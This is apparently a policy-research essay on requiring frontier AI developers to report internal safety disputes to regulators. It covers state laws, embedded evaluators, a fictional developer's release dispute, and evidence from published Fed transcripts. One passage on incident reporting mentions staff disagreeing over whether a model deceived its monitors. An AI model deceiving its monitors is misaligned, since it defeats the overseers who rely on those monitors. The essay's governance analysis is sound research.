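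An attorney general who heard about a dispute could still investigate. Both states give their attorneys general broad powers to supervise charities, so the commitments matter partly because they give them a reason to keep watching OpenAI.

The table shows how the authorities or the public might still learn of a safety dispute under each law or commitment. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and no court or regulator has applied them to such a case.

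| Law or commitment | What might reveal a dispute | Who would see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A report by safety staff | The attorney general or a federal authority | Whenever an employee makes one |
| New York, RAISE Act | A further reporting duty, if the state creates one | The new state office, and possibly the public | Not before 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The audit of internal controls | The public, with redactions | Once a year from 2028 |
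| EU code of practice | A change in who oversees risk | The AI Office | Within five business days of the update |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | The outside assessment of governance | The Commerce Department | At least every six months |
| OpenAI's commitments | Notice of a significant governance change | Delaware's attorney general | Before the change |

### Why incident reports and whistleblowing are not enough

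Companies usually file incident reports after something has gone wrong, while a director who votes against a release is trying to prevent that. In the example, the authorities would learn of the dispute from an incident report only if the model later caused harm, and even then the company would not have to mention that three people had predicted the harm.

The company is also the first to decide whether an event qualifies as an incident. People inside the company may disagree, for example about whether a model deceived its monitors or merely malfunctioned. If managers conclude that it malfunctioned, they will file no report, and the authorities will not hear from those who disagreed unless one of them becomes a whistleblower.

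Whistleblowing depends on an individual's willingness to take a personal risk, and it covers fewer disputes than one might expect. SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports that a model is being released despite inconclusive tests. Inconclusive tests are a good reason to vote against a release, but they may not give the employee reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger.

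OpenAI's 2023 crisis would have been a difficult case for SB 53, had the law existed then. Toner and McCauley were not employees, so the law would not have protected them. Sutskever might have qualified as a covered employee, but his memo mainly accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, which is not in itself a catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so he would have had a stronger claim if OpenAI's framework had promised a safety review for every model and he had evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped it.

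Whistleblowing has some advantages over a company's duty to report. Employees can use it without resigning, and the company does not write the account. They can also give a regulator test results that no company would put in a public filing. But whistleblowing mainly alerts authorities to a danger or a violation. If companies had to report disputes, authorities and perhaps the public would also learn that the people responsible for preventing such dangers could not agree, even if none of them came forward.

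### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

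OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

By then, METR had used its access to contradict Anthropic publicly on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's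 August risk report had understated this acceleration.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Investors could compare the company's account with an outsider's before the shares began trading nine days later. It is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the filing.

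This dispute became public without anyone resigning, because METR had access to internal data and Anthropic could not veto its report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned that the two disagreed, and roughly by how much, but could not check who was right.

Evaluators are less certain to expose a dispute among directors or trustees. METR's published disagreement was over a technical judgement, and employee-like access does not necessarily include board meetings or the trustees' correspondence. These evaluators also lack the legal powers of bank examiners and have access only because the companies agreed to it. If Anthropic ended METR's access after an unwelcome report, METR could say so publicly, but none of the three state laws would specifically require Anthropic to explain why.

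## How a reporting duty for safety disputes could work

Outside evaluators can report only the disputes they see, and only while the developer gives them access. A law could instead require the developer to report when the people who run or oversee it disagree over safety. No published proposal seems to contain exactly this duty, but several contain parts of it.

### The nearest published proposals

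The closest proposal to such a duty comes from Not For Private Gain, which wants OpenAI's first report on progress toward its mission to explain when and how the Safety and Security Committee has required safeguards, or delayed or halted a release. OpenAI must publish a progress report at least once a year under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had held up models on many other occasions by asking questions. He said nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

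That request covers only one company and only occasions when the committee used its power. The report would not have to mention a member who resigned after losing an argument. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed more broadly that developers tell governments, other developers and independent experts about their internal review processes, including cases in which these "were not effective or were not adopted". Releasing a model against a safety committee's advice might count as such a case, although the paper does not discuss that example.

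Two other proposals borrow from securities law. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the one the SEC created for cyberattacks in 2023. They collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings made since November 2022 and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing and computing contracts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make developers report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has automated their own research, and report any material change between quarters within four business days.

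Neither proposal covers disputes. The incident item would apply only after something had affected the business. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the same idea, gives as examples a model that misprices loans and an outage that interrupts a service. If a director resigned over a model that worked well and sold well, the company would have no such effect to report.

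The duty below combines parts of these proposals with features of the auditor rule and the foreign rules on directors. It is an illustration to test the idea, and none of these groups has proposed or endorsed it.

### Which developers and which people

The first choice is whether to extend the securities rule or write a separate one. Until 2012, a private company had to start reporting to the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. Strauss and colleagues would extend the SEC's reach by restoring that threshold. This would cover more large start-ups, but a developer with a few rich investors could still avoid reporting.

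A separate law could cover developers whether or not they have outside shareholders. ARI would cover those that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It warns that the computing test will become less reliable, because more efficient methods may produce equally capable models with less computing. The duty outlined here therefore uses only the spending test.

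The narrowest list of covered people would contain only directors, as in Item 5.02(a). Eckstein and Granov would also make companies explain the departures of senior officers, who may know things that directors do not. At AI developers, this would still leave out Anthropic's trustees and Kolter's committee. The constructed duty covers:

- directors of the developer, and of any company or nonprofit that controls it
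- members of its safety bodies, including a trust that elects directors
- its chief executive
- the officer responsible for its safety framework, whom the developer would have to name, as ARI also proposes

The reporting duty leaves out ordinary safety researchers. A large developer may employ hundreds of them, and many of their disagreements concern research methods or their own careers. Whistleblower laws suit them better, since researchers can use those laws without waiting for the company to decide that a dispute is reportable. The drawback is that the duty would miss someone like OpenAI's Jan Leike, unless he had also been the named officer.

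The burden on a developer would be small. A developer with 15 covered people who stayed five years on average would have to report about three departures a year, most of them probably uneventful.

### Which events

Four events would trigger the duty outlined here: a covered person leaves, the developer or a controlling body removes a covered person, the developer overrules a safety body, or someone cuts a safety body's powers. A duty limited to resignations would miss people who object but stay.

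Leaving includes reaching the end of a term, which US companies do not currently have to explain. Removal includes removal from a safety committee, even if the person remains a director.

The duty needs a narrower definition of overruling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for explaining its governance structure publicly, but only 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments. Outsiders know that OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but not how often they do. Reporting every rejected recommendation could overwhelm a regulator with minor technical points. The hypothetical duty described here therefore applies only when a safety body formally recommends delaying, restricting or stopping the training, internal use or release of a model, and the developer goes ahead anyway.

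The fourth trigger already has a precedent in the agreement with the California Attorney General, which requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. The nonprofit must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain larger changes, such as losing its sole right to appoint the company's directors. That notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed.

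OpenAI does not have to say in either notice whether anyone objected. The duty described here would require it to do so, and would extend the 21-day notice to any cut in a safety body's powers, staff, budget or access to information. A committee may keep its right to halt a release but lose the staff who advise it on when to do so. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee, whose members are all part-time, has any dedicated staff.

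### What makes a dispute relevant to safety

The reporting duty could borrow California's definition of catastrophic risk. But board members often disagree about whether such a risk exists, so a company that thought the objector was wrong could conclude it had nothing to report.

Another option is a list of subjects. Eckstein and Granov suggest that the SEC list types of disagreement that companies must report, such as disputes over fraud or executive pay, without treating the list as complete. The constructed duty's list has four subjects:

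- whether to train, use or release a model, given the harm it might do
- the safeguards and security around a model
- the powers and resources of a safety body
- whether managers gave accurate information about any of these

The last subject would cover a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023. The company attributed that dispute to a breakdown in trust, but some of the alleged deception concerned safety reviews.

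The duty also needs a way to decide whether a dispute fits the list. The company has a reason to call it a clash of personalities, while a departing director with a grievance has a reason to call it a safety matter. Under the duty outlined here, a dispute counts if either side says in writing that it concerns a listed subject, and the other side may disagree in the same filing. This would produce some reports of petty quarrels, so the objector must also have raised the concern before leaving, in a vote, a memo or a recorded meeting.

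The duty would depend on whether objections had been recorded in the 12 months before the person left, regardless of why they left. The reason for a departure can be hard to establish, as Peter Thiel's exit from Meta showed. The rule on departing auditors also looks back at earlier disagreements.

### Whose knowledge counts

Item 5.02(a) covers only disagreements that executive officers know about, so it could miss a complaint like Ilya Sutskever's memo, which went only to OpenAI's independent directors.

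Under this duty, the company would count as knowing whatever any of its other directors, safety body members or executive officers knows. It would also have to ask each departing person whether they had objected to anything on the list, so it could not avoid a report by failing to ask.

Counting directors' knowledge as the company's creates a difficulty if the complaint is about the chief executive. The directors would have to reveal a confidential complaint to the staff who prepare the filing, and those staff work for the chief executive. The independent directors could instead send the report to the regulator themselves.

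### When to report, and to whom

Four business days is a reasonable deadline for reporting a departure. Companies already meet that deadline for Form 8-K, and ARI chose it too. It is less suitable when a developer overrules a safety body, because the model could be in use before the report arrives. The duty described here would then require a report before the developer goes ahead or within four business days, whichever comes first.

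Safety reports also need a different recipient from securities filings. Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body receiving safety information must be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it and remain impartial. The SEC has long experience with disclosure, but its staff would struggle to judge whether a biological test was adequate. Either the Commerce Department or New York's new AI office would be a more natural choice if it had enough technical staff.

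Deciding how much to publish is harder. A fully public report would reach employees, customers and investors, but a company would struggle to describe an unresolved test of the model's weapons capabilities without helping people who want to misuse it. Its lawyers would probably make the report as vague as possible. A fully confidential report could be much more specific, but the public would have to trust the regulator to act on it.

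Other proposals would give regulators more detail than the public. ARI would keep the filings confidential and require public summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers more useful to the public and less commercially sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests broad public summaries about models that developers use internally, with sensitive details going to regulators and trusted third parties. Some information could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

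A reporting duty could handle departures and removals in two stages. On the fourth business day, the developer would send the regulator a full report and publish a notice of who has left and whether there was a safety dispute. Ten business days later, it would publish a summary of the dispute and the other side's response. Reports about overruling a safety body would stay confidential unless someone left over the decision, but the developer would have to publish a yearly count of them. Cuts to a safety body's powers would become public when they took effect.

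### What the report and the response would contain

The SEC asks only for a brief description of a departing director's disagreement. Eckstein and Granov would require companies to state explicitly whether there was a disagreement and to disclose the reason for the departure, how much the company already knew about it, and the director's severance package. The severance package matters because a large payment may help explain a director's silence.

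The hypothetical duty would also require the company to disclose the decision in dispute, what the objector wanted, how each side voted and what the company did next. The company would give test results and other technical evidence only to the regulator.

Eckstein and Granov would also make the departing person sign the company's account or submit a different one. A director who did neither could face a penalty if the company had left out something material, as could one who signed a misleading account. They recognise that these penalties might discourage someone who had signed a false account from correcting it later, because that would mean admitting fault. They therefore suggest lower penalties, or even rewards, for late corrections.

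Under this hypothetical duty, the departing person would see the draft summary at least five business days before publication. They could sign it, respond to it or do neither, and the filing would record their choice. Only a knowingly false statement would bring a penalty, because penalising silence seems too harsh when a trustee may have no lawyer and only a few days to respond.

If nobody reports a dispute, both sides would give a negative confirmation. Indian companies have shown how easily a general statement that there was "no other material reason" becomes a template. The constructed form would instead ask questions with yes or no answers:

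- In the past 12 months, did you vote against or object in writing to a decision on any listed subject?
- Did anyone refuse or ignore your request for safety information?
- Has anyone offered you money or other benefits in return for your silence?

A person can call almost any departure "personal", but answering "no" to the first question is harder when the minutes record a vote.

### Protection for the person who responds

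A right to respond does little for someone whose contract forbids responding. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI's former exit agreements barred people from doing anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Almost any critical response letter would have breached them. The duty described here would make such terms unenforceable against a response letter and forbid a company to cancel someone's shares for writing one.

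Congress is considering related protections. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Trustees and outside directors are not ordinary employees, so a reporting duty would need to protect them separately.

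A company could also threaten to sue for defamation. Eckstein and Granov recommend a "qualified privilege" for directors who explain a resignation in good faith, the defence that often protects former employers who give a bad reference. The privilege would protect a director who made an honest mistake, but the company could still sue over a malicious lie.

### A fictional dispute

Suppose Larkmoor AI, an invented developer, is a listed company worth $500 billion. Its nonprofit parent has a three-member safety committee chaired by Ines Calder, who is not a director of Larkmoor. The committee can recommend delaying a release, but the chief executive, Daniel Roe, makes the final decision. In April 2027, Larkmoor is preparing to release a model called Heron.

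The company's testers have asked 40 volunteers without specialist training to plan a task related to making a biological weapon. Eleven of the 20 who could use Heron succeeded, as did seven of the 20 who could not. Chance could easily produce that gap in such a small trial, but Heron might also have helped.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the constructed duty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | The testers deliver their results | Nothing |
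| Wednesday 7 April | The committee votes two to one for an eight-week delay and a larger trial | Nothing, unless Larkmoor rejects the advice |
| Friday 9 April | Roe rejects the advice | A confidential report before the release, and by Thursday 15 April at the latest |
| Wednesday 14 April | Larkmoor releases Heron | The regulator must already have the report |
| Friday 16 April | Calder tells Larkmoor that she is resigning | The four-day period begins |
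| Thursday 22 April | Larkmoor reports the resignation | A full report to the regulator and a short public notice |
| Thursday 29 April | Larkmoor sends Calder its draft summary | Five business days for her to respond |
| Thursday 6 May | The public sees both accounts | The summary and the response, published together |

Under existing US rules, Larkmoor would probably not have to file anything under Item 5.02, because Calder is neither its director nor one of its officers. Under the constructed duty, its public summary might read:

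> Ines Calder resigned as chair of the safety committee on 16 April. The committee had voted two to one to recommend delaying Heron for eight weeks to repeat a test of biological risk. The chief executive rejected this advice because he considered the model's safeguards sufficient. The company has since begun a larger trial.

Calder's response might read:

> The summary is accurate but leaves out why I resigned. Nobody had tested the safeguards against the method our volunteers used. I asked twice for evidence that the safeguards would work and received none.

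Neither text reveals the weapons task or the volunteers' scores, which only the regulator would see. Readers would learn that Roe and Calder disagreed about the safeguards, and a customer or journalist could ask Larkmoor whether it had tested those safeguards. The response is also specific enough for the regulator to check.

The earlier report might reach the regulator only a day before the release. The constructed duty would not let the regulator stop Heron, so the warning would be useful only if another law allowed that. ARI would let senior federal officials halt a release for 72 hours, and longer with a court's permission, if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An inconclusive trial might not meet that standard. But ARI also says that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should pause until they have resolved it. If Larkmoor's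 safety framework contained such a rule, the report would show that Roe had broken it.

### Three ways around the duty

Larkmoor might first try to present the resignation as personal, announcing that Calder had left because of a difficult working relationship with Roe and offering her a $2 million advisory contract in the hope that she would agree to this account. This would fail if she answered the form truthfully, because her statement alone would make the dispute reportable. Even if she lied, the regulator would already have the report from 14 April or earlier, which records that Roe overruled her committee a few days before she resigned. To hide the dispute completely, Larkmoor would have had to conceal that decision too, and the other two committee members knew about it.

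Larkmoor could instead persuade Calder to stay until her term ended in June, then replace her. The duty would still apply, because the end of a term counts as a departure and she had objected within the previous 12 months. If her term ran until May 2028, her objection would be too old to appear in the exit report, but Larkmoor would still have had to report overruling her committee in April 2027.

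The third route would succeed. Before the committee votes, Roe calls Calder and says he will reject any delay. He warns that the committee would lose its influence in an open conflict. She agrees to have the committee "note the results and request further information". Because the committee has made no recommendation, Roe overrules nobody, and Calder does not resign. Larkmoor releases Heron on 14 April without filing a report.

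Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee caused more delays by asking questions than by making formal requests, which suggests that informal influence is a normal part of how such a committee works. Managers could also informally persuade a committee not to make a request. The duty could cover every written concern instead of only formal recommendations, but people might then stop writing their concerns down.

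### The size of the penalty

New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If news of Calder's resignation lowered Larkmoor's share price by 1%, its shareholders would lose $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine. A fall of 3.1%, the average Dewally and Peck found after conflict resignations, would cost them $15.5 billion.

A fine is a weaker deterrent if Larkmoor might not get caught. It deters concealment only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the benefit of hiding the dispute. If that chance were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion to outweigh the benefit of avoiding a $5 billion loss. Legislatures are unlikely to fine a company a tenth of its value for failing to file a report.

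These figures exaggerate the temptation to conceal the dispute in some respects. Investors might not care about it, or might be glad that Roe refused to delay. Hiding it might only postpone the fall in the share price, and a later discovery could make the fall larger and lead to lawsuits. Most importantly, the few people who decide whether to conceal it own only part of the company. The table shows what they could lose, using invented shareholdings and the same one-in-ten chance of a penalty.

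| Who benefits from concealment | Value of shares | Loss from a 1% fall | Fine needed to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders together | $500 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| The chief executive | $5 billion | $50 million | $500 million |
| The company's top lawyer | $10 million | $100,000 | $1 million |

A $1 million fine is trivial for the company and for a chief executive with a large stake, but could matter to the lawyer who prepares the filing. The hypothetical duty would therefore require a named officer to certify each report and to pay a fine for any knowing falsehood in it. Eckstein and Granov also favour penalising departing directors personally, as well as companies. They note that the SEC has obtained large sums from individuals, including $20 million from Elon Musk over misleading statements in 2018.

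Smaller fines would be enough if regulators caught more violations. Eckstein and Granov found few cases in which the SEC enforced Item 5.02. In one, Universal Bioenergy had failed to report its former chief executive's resignation, but it had also failed to file five annual and thirteen quarterly reports. Eckstein and Granov suggest that SEC examiners interview some departing directors and their colleagues, then compare the answers with the company's filing.

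A regulator could interview every covered person who left a frontier developer, since there would be so few of them. If this raised the chance of a penalty from one in ten to one in two, the fine needed to deter Larkmoor's lawyer would fall from $1 million to $200,000. The fine needed to deter the company would still be $10 billion.

Delaying a model's release might deter a large company better than a fine. The law could bar a developer from releasing its next model until it had filed any missing report. If the model would earn $20 million a day, a ten-day wait would postpone $200 million in revenue. The developer might recover some of that revenue later, but it could lose customers to a competitor while it waited. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty would grow with the company's business.

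The law should also avoid punishing companies for honest disclosure. Under ARI's plan, a developer could face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and it could correct mistakes made in good faith. The constructed duty follows this approach, so Larkmoor would not break the reporting law by admitting that Roe had overruled the committee. The regulator could still act if the decision itself had broken another law.

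### Paying people to speak

Rewards could persuade directors and trustees to report disputes when the threat of fines would not. According to LawAI, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

For directors who resign, Eckstein and Granov point to the "resignation rule" designed by Hamdani and Kraakman. A director would send the board a resignation letter describing the misconduct she suspected, the facts behind her suspicion, and how she had tried to get the board to act. If later events proved her right, the company or its insurer would pay her a large fixed sum. She would not qualify if she had failed to warn the board before resigning, or if the board had immediately taken action that made her resignation unnecessary.

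This could compensate a director for the board seats she might lose by protesting, but it would be hard to apply to safety disputes. An accounting fraud usually leaves evidence that investigators can find later. Calder's warning might lead Larkmoor to run the larger trial, discover a weakness and fix it before anyone was harmed. Her warning would then have worked, but there would be no disaster to prove her right. A better test would be whether an auditor or regulator later confirmed the facts in her letter, such as Larkmoor's failure to test its safeguards against the volunteers' method.

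Rewards also conflict with immediate publication. Hamdani and Kraakman thought directors might be less frank if their letters became public immediately, and the SEC might have to exempt the letters from its disclosure rule. If disclosure had two stages, Calder could give the regulator a detailed letter that qualified for a reward and publish a shorter response.

Developers could adopt much of this design without a new law. A developer could promise in its published safety framework to report whenever it overruled its safety committee, and to let departing members respond. California's SB 53 makes commitments in these frameworks legally binding, as METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* notes, so a developer that made this promise and then hid a dispute could face a fine.

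## How disclosure could change what boards say and do

In the invented Larkmoor example, the chief executive kept a dispute out of the company's reports by phoning the committee's chair before the vote. Real executives could do the same. A duty to report safety disputes depends on people recording their objections, but it also gives them and their companies a new reason not to. If that reason is strong enough, the duty could suppress the dissent it is meant to reveal.

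### How a duty could silence objections

Suppose a director doubts that a model is ready for release. Without a reporting duty, she can vote no, lose, and stay on good terms with her colleagues. Under a reporting duty, the company may have to publish her objection if she leaves within a year, so the chief executive has a reason to talk her out of objecting. She might raise her doubts privately and then vote yes. Whoever takes the minutes might write only that the board "discussed the release". When a board seat opens, the company might look for someone with no history of objecting.

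Directors already guard what they write and say. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Sam Altman by disappearing email because he feared a leak, although no rule required OpenAI to disclose such disputes. Directors also stay silent to protect their chances of future board seats or out of loyalty to colleagues. The effect of a disclosure duty on candor would therefore be only the caution it added to what already exists.

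Publicity can also improve behaviour. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes two effects that economists expect when people care about looking competent to outsiders. Under the "discipline" effect, people prepare more carefully because others will judge their work. Under the "conformity" effect, those who are unsure of their judgement avoid standing out so that they won't be the only one who was wrong. Some theories predict instead that people confident of their ability will exaggerate their differences to look clever.

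### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The closest natural experiment took place at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. When every seat is full, seven governors and 12 regional Reserve Bank presidents speak at its meetings, but only 12 of the 19 vote.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had taped meetings of its policy committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and all future ones, after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they knew the public would read them.

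Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. They recorded whether each speaker disagreed aloud with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage applied the same test to formal votes, which the Fed had published all along, and found that publishing the transcripts had not affected them. This suggests that members voiced less disagreement because the debate was now public, not because they agreed more.

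The raw numbers are less clear-cut. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts dissents by voting members in the four years before and the four years after 1993, with 32 meetings in each period.

| Dissents by voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken, by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Spoken, by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal votes, by governors | 16 | 2 |
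| Formal votes, by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

Dissenting votes fell by 63% and spoken dissents by 44%. If the transcripts were the only cause, votes should have changed little. Something else may also have reduced disagreement, such as Greenspan's growing dominance or the arrival of new governors. Easier economic decisions are a less likely explanation, since the Fed changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

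Swank and colleagues think part of the debate moved to private meetings beforehand. The governors worked in the same buildings as Greenspan and could settle their differences with him in advance, while the regional presidents took no part in those talks. This would explain why dissent fell most among governors. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors' meeting the day before was a much truer exchange of ideas than the formal one. But he joined after the change, so we can't tell from his account whether such talks mattered less before 1993.

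The split between the two groups lasted. Regional presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). Governors had cast more than half of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993.

Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse what members talked about. They reasoned that publicity should matter most to newcomers, who still had a reputation to make, so they compared how newer and more experienced members of the Fed changed after 1993. They also analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members mostly prepared their remarks on the economy in advance, but in the discussion of interest rates they had to respond to Greenspan and to each other.

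They found both effects. Relative to experienced colleagues, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics in the prepared part than they had before. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to fewer topics. Based on newcomers' wording, Hansen and colleagues estimated that newcomers had also become less likely to disagree with Greenspan. This result is weaker than the others because they found no significant difference when they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who disagreed.

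Newcomers nevertheless became more influential, in that Greenspan and others were more likely to take up topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. They do not claim that interest rate decisions improved, however, and a newcomer could be wrong about a topic that others took up.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) applied a statistical model to 5,570 recommendations by FOMC members from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Once members knew that the transcripts would be public, dissent fell on average, but their recommendations became more accurate overall. Accuracy improved during recessions and worsened during booms. Members who habitually favoured high or low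 rates moderated their views to look like impartial experts. The accuracy estimates depend heavily on the model, since nobody can directly observe which recommendation was correct.

### How far a company board resembles the committee

Corporate boards and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee both consist of accomplished people who care about their reputations and prefer to present a united front. Both may also have a dominant leader. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) finds that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. A director facing a powerful chief executive is in a similar position to those other members.

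Companies could avoid creating a record more easily than the Fed can. The Fed tries to follow the principles of a federal law on open meetings, which discourages the whole committee from settling matters privately in advance, though some members still met beforehand. Company directors can call each other at any time, and they don't have to vote on safety eight times a year, as the Fed's committee does on monetary policy.

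Preparation might also help directors less than it helps FOMC members, who have their own research staff. Outside directors depend largely on what managers tell them, so even those who read a misleading safety report in full would still be misinformed.

The Fed studies provide almost no evidence on whether companies would appoint more compliant directors. Greenspan did not choose the other committee members, and Hansen and colleagues' main results cover only people who were already on the committee when the rule changed. That risk is probably smaller at Anthropic and OpenAI, where an outside body elects most or all of the directors. Chinese boards, whose dissenting votes are published, are a closer comparison, but researchers have no comparable record from before publication began.

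The Fed's experience suggests that board members would probably speak less freely in some formal discussions if they had a reporting duty. It is much less clear that their decisions would get worse.

Delaying publication does little to protect candid discussion. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) changed their behaviour even though the public would not read their words for five years. After a delay that long, the AI model in dispute would be obsolete. Filing reports confidentially with a regulator should protect candour more, because future employers would not see them. However, the chief executive would still know who had objected, and the public would have to rely on the regulator to act.

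A narrower trigger could protect early discussion. At the Bank of England, members of the interest rate committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. A developer's board could likewise keep its first discussion private and record each director's final position with reasons. The public would not learn of doubts that a director raised in the first discussion and dropped under pressure before giving a final position.

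### Threatening to trigger a report

A director who opposes a release could threaten to resign unless the board postpones it. Her resignation would force the company to file a report. With the invented figures for Larkmoor, an eight-week delay would postpone about $1.1 billion in revenue, while a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $5 billion. The company might give in even if her objection were wrong.

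A well-designed duty would require the company to report a director's recorded objection when she leaves, whether or not she wants it to. She could still choose when to resign, but she could not trade her silence for concessions, as directors could under the SEC's rule before 2004.

Some leverage may also be desirable, because a lone director who has found a serious flaw otherwise has only one vote. But the threat of disclosure works just as well for someone who wants a larger budget or a different chief executive. The constructed duty requires an earlier recorded objection, which would stop an impulsive threat but not a planned one.

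Confidential filing would remove most of this leverage, since the threat depends on publicity. But it would weaken a director with a good case as much as one with a bad case, and the public would not hear from either. A short delay in disclosure would help a company that was vulnerable for only a few weeks, for instance while selling shares, but the people buying those shares would not know about the dispute.

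The law could instead require a report only when at least two people objected. A bluff by one person would then fail, but the rule would also exclude people who protest alone, as Thomas Perkins did at Hewlett-Packard and Dominique Mielle did at PG&E.

### A run of staff or investors

In a bank run, customers withdraw their money partly because they expect others to. Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Its value depends on a small number of researchers who could find work elsewhere within days, and many of them hold its shares. If a safety chief's resignation convinced some of them that others were about to leave, they might leave first. Investors might hold back money the company needed for its next model.

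In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour but given no examples, so employees could hardly judge whether the directors were right. More disclosure might have calmed them, or it might have divided them further.

Listed companies have usually survived news of governance disputes, and in Dewally and Peck's study their shares later outperformed the market. This is somewhat reassuring, but few of those companies probably depended as heavily as AI developers do on staff who can easily leave.

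Confidential filing would give a developer time to replace the person involved and fix the problem, but employees and investors wouldn't learn about a dispute that might have given them good reason to leave. Confidentiality would also be limited at a listed developer, because Item 5.02 would still make a director's disagreement public. Only disputes involving other people, such as trustees or members of a nonprofit's safety committee, could stay confidential.

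A badly designed delay could even make a run more likely. Under the constructed duty, the explanation comes ten business days after the first notice. During that time, staff and investors would have reason to worry but too little information to judge the dispute. Publishing the notice and both accounts together would be safer, but the public would learn of the dispute two weeks later. A narrower trigger would do little to prevent a run, since a dispute serious enough to start one would probably meet any reasonable test.

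### Mistaking conflict for danger

Disagreement is normal on a committee that works well. Iaryczower and colleagues report that 22% of the recommendations FOMC members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, although only 7% of formal votes were dissents. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, cites a larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40% of private votes but only 9% of published decisions. Readers who see only the published figure may underestimate how often sensible people disagree, and so overreact when they learn of a dispute.

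An example shows how far they could go wrong. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous. Someone on the board objects to nine of the dangerous models and to 20% of the safe ones. Resignations follow two of the dangerous releases and 1% of the safe ones.

| What triggers a report | Reports | Reports about dangerous models | Dangerous models with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded objection | 207 | 9 | 1 |
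| A resignation over the release | 12 | 2 | 8 |

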